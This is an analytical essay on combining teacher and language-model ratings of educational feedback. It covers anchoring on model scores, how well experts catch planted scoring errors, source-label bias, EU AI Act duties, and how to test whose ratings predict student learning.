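Collecting human scores before anyone sees the model's takes extra work. It would be quicker to show teachers the model's score first, and a good model might save them from mistakes. The danger is anchoring, because the model's score may pull theirs towards it. Suppose a teacher working alone would give a hint $h$, the model gives it $m$, and seeing the model's score moves her a fraction $w$ of the way towards it. She then reports

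$$s = (1-w)h + wm$$

If a teacher would have given 8 out of 10 on her own, the model gives 4, and she gives the model's score a weight of $w = 0.3$, she reports 6.8. Her gap with the model shrinks from 4 points to 2.8, so a panel that calls in another rater for gaps above 3 points would not call one in. The model also gets more weight than intended. It should count for a third of an average of two teachers and a model, but if 30% of each teacher's score also comes from the model, its actual weight is $\tfrac13 + \tfrac23 \times 0.3$, or 53%.

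Anchoring doesn't always make scores worse. If the teachers' and the model's errors are independent, with variances $\sigma_h^2$ and $\sigma_m^2$, the average of $n$ anchored teachers has an error variance of

$$\frac{(1-w)^2\sigma_h^2}{n} + w^2\sigma_m^2$$

If both variances are 1 and $w$ is 0.3, a single teacher's error variance falls from 1 to 0.58, because she has in effect consulted a second rater. But the error variance of ten teachers' average score rises from 0.10 to 0.14, because they all share part of the model's error and averaging can't remove it.

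If teachers score blind, the panel can blend in the model's scores later at any weight, and take them out again if the model turns out to be poor. A panel that shows teachers the model's scores first can't recover their blind scores, because it doesn't know how far each teacher moved.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested how a model's suggestions affected 410 crowdworkers who labelled texts for subjective qualities. Those who saw the suggestions often adopted them, and their answers as a group came to resemble the model's. They worked no faster but felt more confident. When the researchers tested the model against these workers' answers, its F1 score on some labels was up to 0.56 higher than against the answers of unaided workers. Teachers know the subject, so they may adopt a model's suggestions less readily than crowdworkers do.

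Earlier scores can anchor models too. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) compared a model's scores for the same answers with and without a low earlier score in the prompt, and concluded that earlier scores compromise a model's independence. A panel should therefore also hide the teachers' scores from the model.

### EduPanel

Dong and colleagues ran a more detailed test with 12 experts from universities in Taiwan, all of whom had teaching experience. The experts scored teaching videos, not feedback. The 12 videos covered topics such as meiosis and Kepler's third law. The experts used ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and whether the vocabulary suited a particular student, and they scored each from 1 to 5.

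In the first round, the experts scored every video blind. In the second, they saw the model's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each score, and could revise their own. The researchers warned the experts that the model could be wrong, but did not tell them that some of its scores had been replaced with false ones at least two points away from the originals. The analysis used 26 of these false scores, 17 too low and 9 too high.

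The experts' mean error on the scores that the researchers had left alone fell from 0.87 points in the blind round to 0.73 in the assisted round. Part of this improvement comes from the choice of reference scores. One researcher set them after reading the blind scores, the experts' discussion and the model's commentary. If the commentary moved the reference scores towards the model's, an expert who moved the same way would appear to improve. The improvement was 0.05 to 0.10 points, instead of 0.14, when measured against four other sets of reference scores, all calculated from blind scores alone. No group scored the videos twice without the model, so some of the improvement may also come from scoring them a second time.

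The same reference favoured the model even more. Measured against it, the model's mean error was 0.55, much lower than the experts'. Measured against the blind human consensus, its error was 0.85, about level with the median expert's 0.87. However, the researcher may sometimes have been right to side with the model. One video placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division. The model identified the error, while all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct. Scoring against a blind consensus counts the model as wrong in a case like this, so its true error could lie between the two figures.

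The experts also agreed more with one another after seeing the model's scores, with Krippendorff's alpha rising from 0.38 to 0.50. Dong and colleagues take this as a benefit that doesn't depend on the reference. But anchoring would have the same effect, since people who move towards the same number end up closer together whether or not it is right. The typical spread of the experts' scores for one item fell from 0.98 to 0.85, as it would if everyone had moved 13% of the way to the model's score. That is a small shift, perhaps because the experts had already given a blind score and had to decide to change it.

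#### Noticing planted errors

The experts gave the planted errors an average agreement rating of 2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.85 for the model's sound scores. Dong and colleagues summarise the difference with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.77, which is the chance that a randomly chosen planted error gets a lower agreement rating than a randomly chosen sound score, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 would mean that the experts could not tell the two apart, and 1 would mean that they always could.

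If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as catching an error, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the sound scores. This is well above guessing but would make a poor safety check. If a model scored 10 of 100 hints badly wrong and a teacher checked its scores with the same success, she would object to about 4 of the 10 bad scores and 9 of the 90 good ones. She would miss most of the errors, and about two-thirds of her objections would be mistaken. The experts did better on large errors, catching 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors.

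An expert can also doubt a score without acting on it. The experts revised only 17% of their ratings where the model was sound and 21% (about 66 of 312) where the researchers had planted an error. About 11 of those 66 revisions moved towards the false score and away from the reference, which gives what the paper calls a misdirection rate of 17%.

Dong and colleagues compare this 17% with a 16% rate of helpful changes, but the 16% is a share of all ratings on sound scores, revised or not. If the 17% were also a share of all ratings, about 53 ratings would have been misled, which is most of those revised. The paper's wording supports the smaller number, but the difference matters too much for a school to rely on the percentage alone.

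### Which errors people correct

A model can judge too harshly or too generously, and people may not catch both kinds of error equally well. Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, studied 11 teaching assistants on a University of Michigan economics course who used FeedbackWriter, a system running on GPT-4o. For each item on an essay rubric, the system highlights the relevant sentences, gives a verdict on whether the student has met the item, and drafts a comment. The verdicts are already filled in when the teaching assistant opens the essay, but the comment boxes are empty, so that nothing reaches a student unless the teaching assistant inserts it.

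The assistants reversed 11.3% of GPT-4o's verdicts and kept the rest. An expert who marked 60 of the essays, giving 2,100 verdicts, disagreed with GPT-4o on 15.4%. By that standard, the assistants made about a quarter fewer corrections than they should have. The comparison is rough because it relies on one expert and a different mix of essays, but the shortfall is what anchoring would produce.

In interviews, assistants said that the model tended to be too strict and that they preferred this to a model that was too lenient. They reported that when it wrongly flagged something as missing from a student's work, they reread the passage and reversed the verdict, but when it missed a real problem, they had no reason to look again. On a feedback panel, a teacher would likewise reread a hint after a false warning that it gives away the answer, but not after a false pass. Lu and colleagues did not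 measure how often the assistants corrected each kind of error.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) measured whether teachers keep their own judgement in an experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's five answers, a list showing which were correct, and a mark of 5 out of 10. The mark was always wrong. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved 8, and others saw work with one, which deserved 2. The researchers told half the teachers that the mark came from a colleague and the other half that it came from an AI system. The teachers then gave their own marks.

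| Mark deserved | Mark shown | Average error left, "colleague" | Average error left, "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers left more of the error in a harsh mark uncorrected when they thought the mark came from AI. The gap is 14% in the table and 22% after adjusting for differences between the teachers. For generous marks, the AI label made no statistically significant difference.

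The table also partly supports the assistants' preference for a strict model, since under either label teachers left larger errors in the generous marks. But they may have been reluctant to give anyone a 2. The planted errors in EduPanel suggest the opposite, because the experts caught 51% of the scores that were too high and 40% of those that were too low. Only nine of the planted scores were too high, so that difference could be chance. The evidence doesn't yet show that a stricter model's errors would be easier to catch.

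When the suggested mark was 3 points out, the teachers' own marks were out by between 1.4 and 1.9 points on average, even though they had a list of correct answers. No teacher marked the work without seeing a suggested mark, so some of this error may come from their own marking style. *Teacher Biases and AI*, a registered trial, includes a group that marks without AI and gives some of the other teachers an assistant designed to be harsh.

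Teachers accepted harsh AI grading mistakes despite their scepticism about AI. On average they were slightly unwilling to let AI grade, and they rated the AI marker's ability below a colleague's. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, quotes Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, as saying that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant." The extra deference to harsh AI marks was clearest among younger teachers and those confident with technology, although the differences between groups were uncertain.

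### Judging first, then looking

Teachers might keep their own judgement if they form it before seeing the model's output. Ersozlu, Ledger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented judgement in teacher performance assessment*, tried this with six people who assess trainee teachers in Australia. The trainees submit portfolios of lesson plans, samples of their students' work and reflections. The assessors marked one portfolio unaided, then another with a system built on GPT-4 that drafted feedback and quoted the evidence for it. They were told to form an initial judgement before viewing the draft, check the draft against the portfolio, and take responsibility for the final decision.

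With AI, the average marking time fell from 79 minutes to about 13, while the feedback grew from about 250 words to about 600. In those 13 minutes, assessors had to read the portfolio, reach a view, check the quoted evidence and edit the feedback. They normally spend three to four hours on a portfolio. The times with AI are approximate and the two portfolios were different, but assessors working this much faster probably had little time to form their own judgement first.

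The system and the assessors strongly agreed in 52% of the judgements that the researchers compared, partly agreed in 26%, and reached different conclusions in 15%. In the remaining 7%, the system cited evidence that the assessors had not mentioned. The differences were still useful, because in the discussion afterwards they led assessors to explain their reasons and go back to the evidence. The system and the assessors differed most often where a judgement depended on context or the evidence was thin.

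A panel can keep this benefit by having its software hide the model's score until the teacher has saved her own. The model's score then can't influence her first score for that hint, although over a long session she may still learn how the model tends to score. If she changes her score after seeing the model's, the software should keep both of her scores and prompt her for a reason. The panel should use her first score to measure agreement or set a reference, but the revised score may be better for deciding what to do about a particular hint.

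### When raters know who wrote the feedback

Knowing whether a person or AI wrote a feedback response can also sway a teacher, even if she never sees the model's score. *Large Language Model–Generated Tutoring Responses Receive Higher Ratings but Are Penalized* describes an experiment that separated this effect from the quality of the response. The researchers took responses that trained tutors had written in real sessions with third- and fourth-grade students, and had a language model respond at the same points in the conversations. Adults and schoolteachers then rated the responses. One group believed that people had written them all, and another believed that AI had.

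Raters considered the model's responses more effective, engaging and responsive than the tutors', but gave the same responses lower ratings when they believed that AI had written them. These two effects work against each other if a panel labels everything truthfully. Suppose the model's hints are 0.6 points better than the tutors' and the AI label lowers their ratings by 0.4. Blind raters would rate the model 0.6 points higher than the tutors, while raters who knew the sources would rate it only 0.2 higher. If the label lowered ratings by 0.7, the tutors would seem to be ahead.

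Some of this prejudice is older than language models. *Same Feedback, Different Source* (2026) cites a 2008 study by Lipnevich and Smith, in which college students rated identical essay feedback as more accurate when they thought it came from an instructor rather than a computer. Experts can also rate AI answers highly when they don't know the source. Salinas et al. (2026) had 16 American law professors write 40 representative questions for contracts courses, answer them, and judge 2,918 anonymous comparisons between human and AI answers. The professors rated the AI answers far higher than their colleagues'.

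A source label therefore doesn't shift teachers' judgement in one consistent direction. The label "AI" lowered their opinion of a tutoring response but made a harsh mark harder for them to overrule. A panel can't predict the effect well enough to correct for it, so hiding the source is safer. AlphaGalileo's *AI evaluates texts without bias* reports that the researchers Germani and Spitale give the same advice for model raters.

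### Who answers for a mixed score

Teachers may find the average of a teacher's score and a model's unconvincing. If a teacher scores a hint 2 and a model scores it 0, the average is 1, which neither gave. Khan, Liow and Ang (2025), in *Human or AI?*, showed 33 teachers in Singapore ten student posters, each with three unlabelled sets of scores: one from teaching assistants, one from GPT-4o and the average of the two. The teaching assistants' scores were the most popular choice for six posters, the model's for four and the average for none.

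That doesn't show that averages are less accurate, because an average can be the best estimate even when few teachers would choose it. Suppose the assistant gives a poster 2 out of 5 and the model gives it 4, so the average is 3. Of ten teachers, four would give it 2, two would give it 3 and four would give it 4. If each picks the score closest to their own, only two pick the average. Yet the 3 differs from the teachers' scores by a mean of 0.8 points, while the 2 and the 4 each differ by 1.0.

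An averaged score is harder to defend than a single rater's score because no rater can give the reasons for it. If a student or tutor challenges it, the teacher can explain only her own score. Whoever decided to average the scores has to explain the rest, including why the model's score counted for half. A panel whose scores have consequences should therefore name that person in advance and keep the separate scores. Some would prefer that a human make every final decision. The teacher could then answer for the whole score, but only if she had the time and authority to disagree with the model.

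The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, including when the results are used to steer a student's learning. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. A school that uses it must assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under the Act, they should also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A school that adapts a general-purpose chatbot for marking may take on the provider's duties, because it has given the system a high-risk purpose.

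A panel that compares hints from two tutors judges the hints, not the students, so it probably falls outside the high-risk category for systems that evaluate learning outcomes. That could change if the model also marks the students' work or if its scores decide what a student does next. If a school uses the scores to evaluate the teachers who wrote the feedback, the high-risk category for systems that monitor and evaluate people at work may apply.

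The Act exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A model rater that a university builds for one study could qualify. A commercial model is less likely to qualify because its developer made it for general use. However, a research panel that uses one to score hints may still avoid the high-risk duties if the scores affect no student or teacher. A school that later used the same rater for real decisions could not rely on either argument.

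The Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for educational systems, so a school should check which date is in force before it adds a model to a panel that affects students.

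## Whose scores track what students learn

Suppose a teacher and a model independently score a hint for guidance, and the teacher gives it 2 out of 2 while the model gives it 0. Asking more teachers would show whether the model's score is unusual, but not whether it is wrong, because judging the model against teachers assumes the teachers are right. To find out who is right, researchers need evidence beyond the raters' scores, such as whether students who receive the hint can later solve a similar problem alone.

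Agreement with teachers says surprisingly little about this. Let $a$ be the correlation between a model's scores and the teachers', and $v$ the correlation between the teachers' scores and what students learn. The model's own correlation with learning can be anywhere in the range

$$av \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-v^2)}$$

If $a$ is 0.8 and $v$ is 0.3, the range runs from −0.33 to 0.81. A model that agrees closely with teachers could predict learning much better than they do, or could give higher scores to feedback from which students learn less. The extremes are unlikely, but agreement alone can't rule them out. Agreement would be much stronger evidence if teachers' scores were known to track learning almost perfectly. With $v$ at 0.95, the range narrows to between 0.57 and 0.95.

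Teachers care about more than learning. If a teacher gives a hint a low score because it is unkind, her students' good test results don't prove her wrong. Outside evidence can settle only disagreements about what helps students learn.

### Why immediate success misleads

The easiest outcome to measure is what a student does right after reading the feedback. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026) studied 10,235 code submissions from an introductory programming course at the University of California, Berkeley, and the AI feedback on them. GPT-4.1 labelled the feedback on the eight MRBench dimensions. It also compared each student's code before and after the feedback to judge how much of it the student had acted on and whether the changes were correct.

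Students acted on more of the feedback that GPT-4.1 rated well, but for most dimensions they did not apply it much more correctly. The clearest exception was feedback that gave the answer away. In the 2024 version of the tutor, students correctly applied an average of 67.8% of the advice they took up from these messages, compared with 50.9% for messages that did not reveal the answer. In the 2025 version the figures were 79.4% and 53.0%, although only about 25 messages gave the answer away. Niousha and colleagues attribute the higher rates to copying. A panel that checked its raters against students' immediate revisions would therefore conclude that raters who penalise answer leakage are mistaken.

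The same model labelled both the feedback and the students' reactions, so its errors could account for some of the link between them. Two people checked only 20 interactions for each task.

Testing students later without help avoids the copying problem and can reverse the conclusion. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Bastani and co-authors in high-school maths, in which AI help without safeguards improved students' performance during practice but lowered it once the help was gone.

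### What students like

One could also check teachers' ratings against students' opinions. Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?*, collected 20,255 essay drafts from 1,899 university students of English. Three systems, two using GPT-4o and one filling in templates, wrote 144,790 comments on the students' language errors. Students could click "like" or "dislike" on any comment, and four teachers with at least nine years' experience each rated a sample of 581.

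The researchers compared teachers' ratings with students' reactions on 295 comments that students had viewed or reacted to. The teachers' average rating for overall quality was 4.12 for liked comments, 3.83 for disliked ones and 4.04 for those viewed without a reaction. The difference between liked and disliked comments was not statistically significant, and neither was any link between students' reactions and the teachers' yes-or-no criteria, such as factual correctness.

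Coyne and colleagues conclude that teachers and students judge fundamentally different things. That may be true, but the test was weak because about 92% of students' reactions were likes, leaving only 45 dislikes in the whole course, and a few heavy users supplied many of the reactions. Nearly half the students never opened the feedback. Teachers' and students' judgments also look closer when the systems are compared as a whole. In the same sample, teachers scored the template system 3.46 and the other two 4.45 and 4.57. Students disliked 10% of the template comments they reacted to, compared with 5% and 7% for the other two systems, though that difference could be due to chance.

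Teachers' ratings could closely match students' reactions without tracking learning, because students can like feedback that teaches them little. In *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (2025), learners classed the feedback as helpful in 94% of cases, yet the learning gains were small and depended on how inclined learners were to seek support. A student may like a comment because it saves work. We can't tell from Coyne and colleagues' data whether students object to doing that work, because nearly all of GPT-4o's comments supplied the correction directly. Their study also had no tests before and after the feedback, so it did not measure learning gains.

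### Feedback during surgery

Observed behaviour is stronger evidence than a click. *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (Kocielnik, Knudsen and colleagues, 2026) used 4,210 remarks that surgeons made to trainees during robot-assisted operations. For an earlier study, people had recorded how the trainees responded. Trainees changed what they were doing after 44% of the remarks and acknowledged 46% of them aloud.

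GPT-4o proposed six criteria for good feedback and scored every remark from 1 to 5 on each, using only the transcript. Two people with surgical knowledge scored 30 remarks. The table gives quadratic weighted kappas for those 30 and rate ratios for the full set.

| Criterion | Kappa, two humans | Kappa, humans and GPT-4o | Rate ratio, changed behaviour | Rate ratio, spoken acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
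| Encouragement | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Urgency | 0.72 | 0.68 | 1.11 | 1.02 (not significant) |
| Actionability | 0.76 | 0.79 | 1.22 | 1.07 |
| Timeliness | 0.44 | 0.54 | 1.24 | 0.88 |
| Clarity | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.97 (not significant) | 1.13 |
| Reflection | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 1.34 |

A rate ratio of 1.22 means each extra point for actionability was associated with a 22% higher rate of behaviour change when the other five scores were equal. An extra point for reflection would correspond to a drop in the chance of a change from 44% to about 32%.

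GPT-4o's scores agreed with the humans' scores about as well as the humans' scores agreed with each other, although comparing GPT-4o with the humans' average gave it an advantage. The margins of error are wide because there were only 30 remarks. For encouragement, the kappa between GPT-4o and the humans could plausibly be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.86.

Higher agreement between raters did not mean that their scores predicted behaviour change better. The humans agreed least on timeliness, which had the strongest positive link to behaviour change, and most on encouragement, which had a negative link. Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3-Next scored the remarks on the same criteria. Their average kappas with GPT-4o were only 0.53 and 0.60, but their scores predicted behaviour change almost as well, with an AUC of 0.73 for each, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4o in the same analysis.

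The low ratio for reflection does not show that reflective questions teach badly. A surgeon who asks "so what does that tell you?" wants the trainee to think rather than move, and trainees did tend to answer aloud. Encouragement usually follows something done well, so the trainee has nothing to change. Judging feedback by immediate behaviour therefore undervalues scaffolding in surgery, much as judging it by immediate revision does in programming. The surgeons also chose their words to fit the moment, so when a trainee reacted quickly after an urgent remark, the urgency of the situation may have been the cause.

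The study gives only weak evidence on whether people or models judge better. GPT-4o's six scores predicted behaviour change with an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.70 for content categories that human experts had assigned to the same remarks. But those categories describe the type of remark rather than its quality, and GPT-4o had read the outcome definitions before proposing its criteria. The study did not test the two human raters' scores as predictors, and 30 remarks would have been too few to do so.

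### Simulated learners

*EducationQ* (Shi, Liang and Xu, 2025) compared raters on dialogues where the researchers knew which teaching had worked, but the learner was a language model. Fourteen models each taught Llama 3.1 70B, exchanging five rounds of messages about each question. The learning gain was the rise in the share of 1,498 questions that the simulated student answered correctly. The researchers then found 148 dialogues in which only one teacher had produced an improvement and paired each with a dialogue that had produced none.

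Seven educators and one of the researchers judged 50 of these pairs without knowing which models had taught. Their majority preference matched the choice of GPT-4o, the evaluator, on 39 pairs (78%). This agreement doesn't show that the judgments were accurate, because the human majority and GPT-4o could in principle both have preferred the unsuccessful dialogue in all 39 pairs.

In Shi and colleagues' study, human raters gave the successful dialogues an average of 7.38 out of 10 and the others 6.41. A statistical model that used GPT-4o's scores to separate successful from unsuccessful dialogues reached 77% accuracy. However, another analysis of the same scores gave an odds ratio above 5,000 for feedback quality in one model's dialogues, a sign that there were too few dialogues for stable estimates. Both kinds of rater seem to have noticed something about effective teaching, but the study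 does not report how often each chose the successful dialogue, which is the figure a panel would need.

The simulated student's improvement was also a weak measure of learning. The student answered the same question again with the whole dialogue still available, so it had nothing to remember and no new problem to solve. The most successful teacher, Llama 3.1 70B, was the same model as the student, but that probably doesn't explain its success, because it also beat two other teachers when Qwen or Mistral models played the student. Whichever model played the student, it could not get bored, lose confidence or forget.

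Results from simulated revisions are less favourable to an off-the-shelf model. In Chu and colleagues' experiment, small language models revised essays in place of students, and another language model scored the revisions. Feedback that GPT-5.1 rated highly did not consistently improve the essays more than feedback it rated poorly. Judges trained for the task did better, though they made little difference to how well the essays were organised.

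### Evidence from real students

Few studies of AI tutoring make it possible to check ratings against human learning. Adak and colleagues classified 88 studies, published up to August 2026, by the strongest claim about learners each could support.

| Evidence reached | Studies |
|---|---|
| At least the quality of the teaching | 76 |
| At least an effect on the task or interaction | 27 |
| At least measured learning by real people | 10 |
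| Transfer to new material or delayed retention | 1 |

Many of the studies set out to do something else, such as build a simulated student, so these counts are not failure rates. But they probably also overstate how often researchers validate ratings, because a study can rate the teaching and measure learning without testing whether one predicts the other. Gai and colleagues' comparison of teaching assistants with a model is more typical. They examined only agreement between raters and state that they did not measure learning. Developers of tutors for schools use model ratings too, but *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026) holds that meaningful impact has to be measured in students' real performance.

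Northcutt and colleagues came closest to properly testing whose scores track what students learn. They gave 2,383 adults, mostly of college age, GRE-style practice questions. The participants were then randomly assigned to spend an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and took a second test without help. AI tutoring raised scores by about 6 percentage points more than the videos did. Separately, 51 expert tutors compared lesson plans and practice problems by different models without knowing which model had written them.

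The experts clearly preferred some models to others, but students' learning gains did not differ detectably between models. Average gains ranged from 12.1 to 16.0 points across 12 AI tutors. Anthropic's Opus models did well in the experts' judgments, but students gained the most with one setting of Opus 4.8 and the third least with Opus 5.

The trial could hardly have detected a connection between expert judgement and learning, so it doesn't show that there is none. The 12 average gains have a variance of about 1.77, and their margins of error imply that chance alone would produce about 1.45. That leaves only about 18% of the variation for real differences between tutors. Even a perfect expert ranking of the tutors would be expected to correlate with the measured gains at only $\sqrt{0.18}$, or 0.42, which is too weak to detect with 12 tutors.

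The trial also gives reason for caution about scoring teaching by its visible features. A program searched the transcripts for six patterns, such as asking the student to explain and inviting an early attempt. Human tutors showed fewer of these patterns on average than any AI tutor, yet their students gained 14.9 points, more than the students of nine of the 12 AI tutors. The comparison is rough because the human tutors spoke while the AI tutors typed, and one pattern required a message of at least 140 words. Northcutt and colleagues had not validated the patterns as predictors of learning.

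None of this shows whether teachers or models are better at rating feedback. The experts judged plans and problems, no language model rated them, and the second test came immediately after the tutoring.

### A study that would decide the matter

A decisive study would begin with several feedback responses to each of many common student mistakes, some written by teachers and some by models. Teachers and model raters would score every response using the same written rubric and the same information about the student, without knowing who wrote it. They would finish scoring before any student results existed. Students who made one of the mistakes would then receive a randomly chosen response to that mistake. A week or more later, they would try a new problem that requires the same idea, without help.

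Random assignment matters because tutors normally fit their help to the student. If weaker students receive longer explanations, long explanations will seem to cause poor results, and a rater who scores them highly will look mistaken.

The researchers could then estimate

$$Y_{ij} = \alpha_{m(j)} + \gamma X_i + \beta_T T_j + \beta_M M_j + u_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $Y_{ij}$ is the delayed test score of student $i$, who received response $j$. The term $\alpha_{m(j)}$ accounts for how hard the mistake is to correct, and $X_i$ is the student's earlier score. $T_j$ and $M_j$ are the teachers' and the model's scores for the response, on a common scale. The last two terms cover other differences between responses and between students.

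If $\beta_T$ is positive and $\beta_M$ is zero, the model's score adds nothing to the teachers' scores. If both coefficients are positive, both scores belong in the average, and the sizes of the coefficients show how much weight each score should get. If both are zero, the rubric may be measuring something other than what helps students learn. For a fair comparison with a single model, the researchers should also repeat the analysis with one teacher's scores at a time.

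Testing whether a rater's scores predict learning takes many students, because one hint rarely changes much. Suppose the true effects of different hints have a standard deviation one-tenth as large as that of the test scores, and a rater's scores correlate with those effects at 0.5. A hint that the rater scores one standard deviation higher would then raise test results by only 0.05 standard deviations on average. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 3,100 students with one hint each, spread over many different hints. If teachers' scores correlate with the true effects at 0.5 and a model's at 0.3, showing that the teachers are better would take almost 20,000 students, assuming the two sets of scores correlate with each other at 0.5.

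Researchers could test fewer students by concentrating on hints that the teachers and the model score differently, since hints they score alike provide little evidence about which of them is right. For each mistake, they could choose one hint that the teachers score a standard deviation above average and the model a standard deviation below, and another with the scores reversed. Under the same assumptions, about 4,900 students would be enough. The raters would have to score many more hints to find such pairs, but that is cheaper than testing another 15,000 students. If earlier test scores explained half the variation in results, adjusting for them would halve the number of students needed.

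A large course could supply enough students over several semesters. The Berkeley programming course has about 1,000 students each semester and already gives automatic feedback whenever a submission fails a test. Its teachers would first have to remove any wrong or harmful hints, as they owe it to students to do, but this would make the remaining hints more alike. The results would then show whether teachers or language models are better at telling good hints from mediocre ones. A separate test with planted errors could show which are better at catching bad hints.
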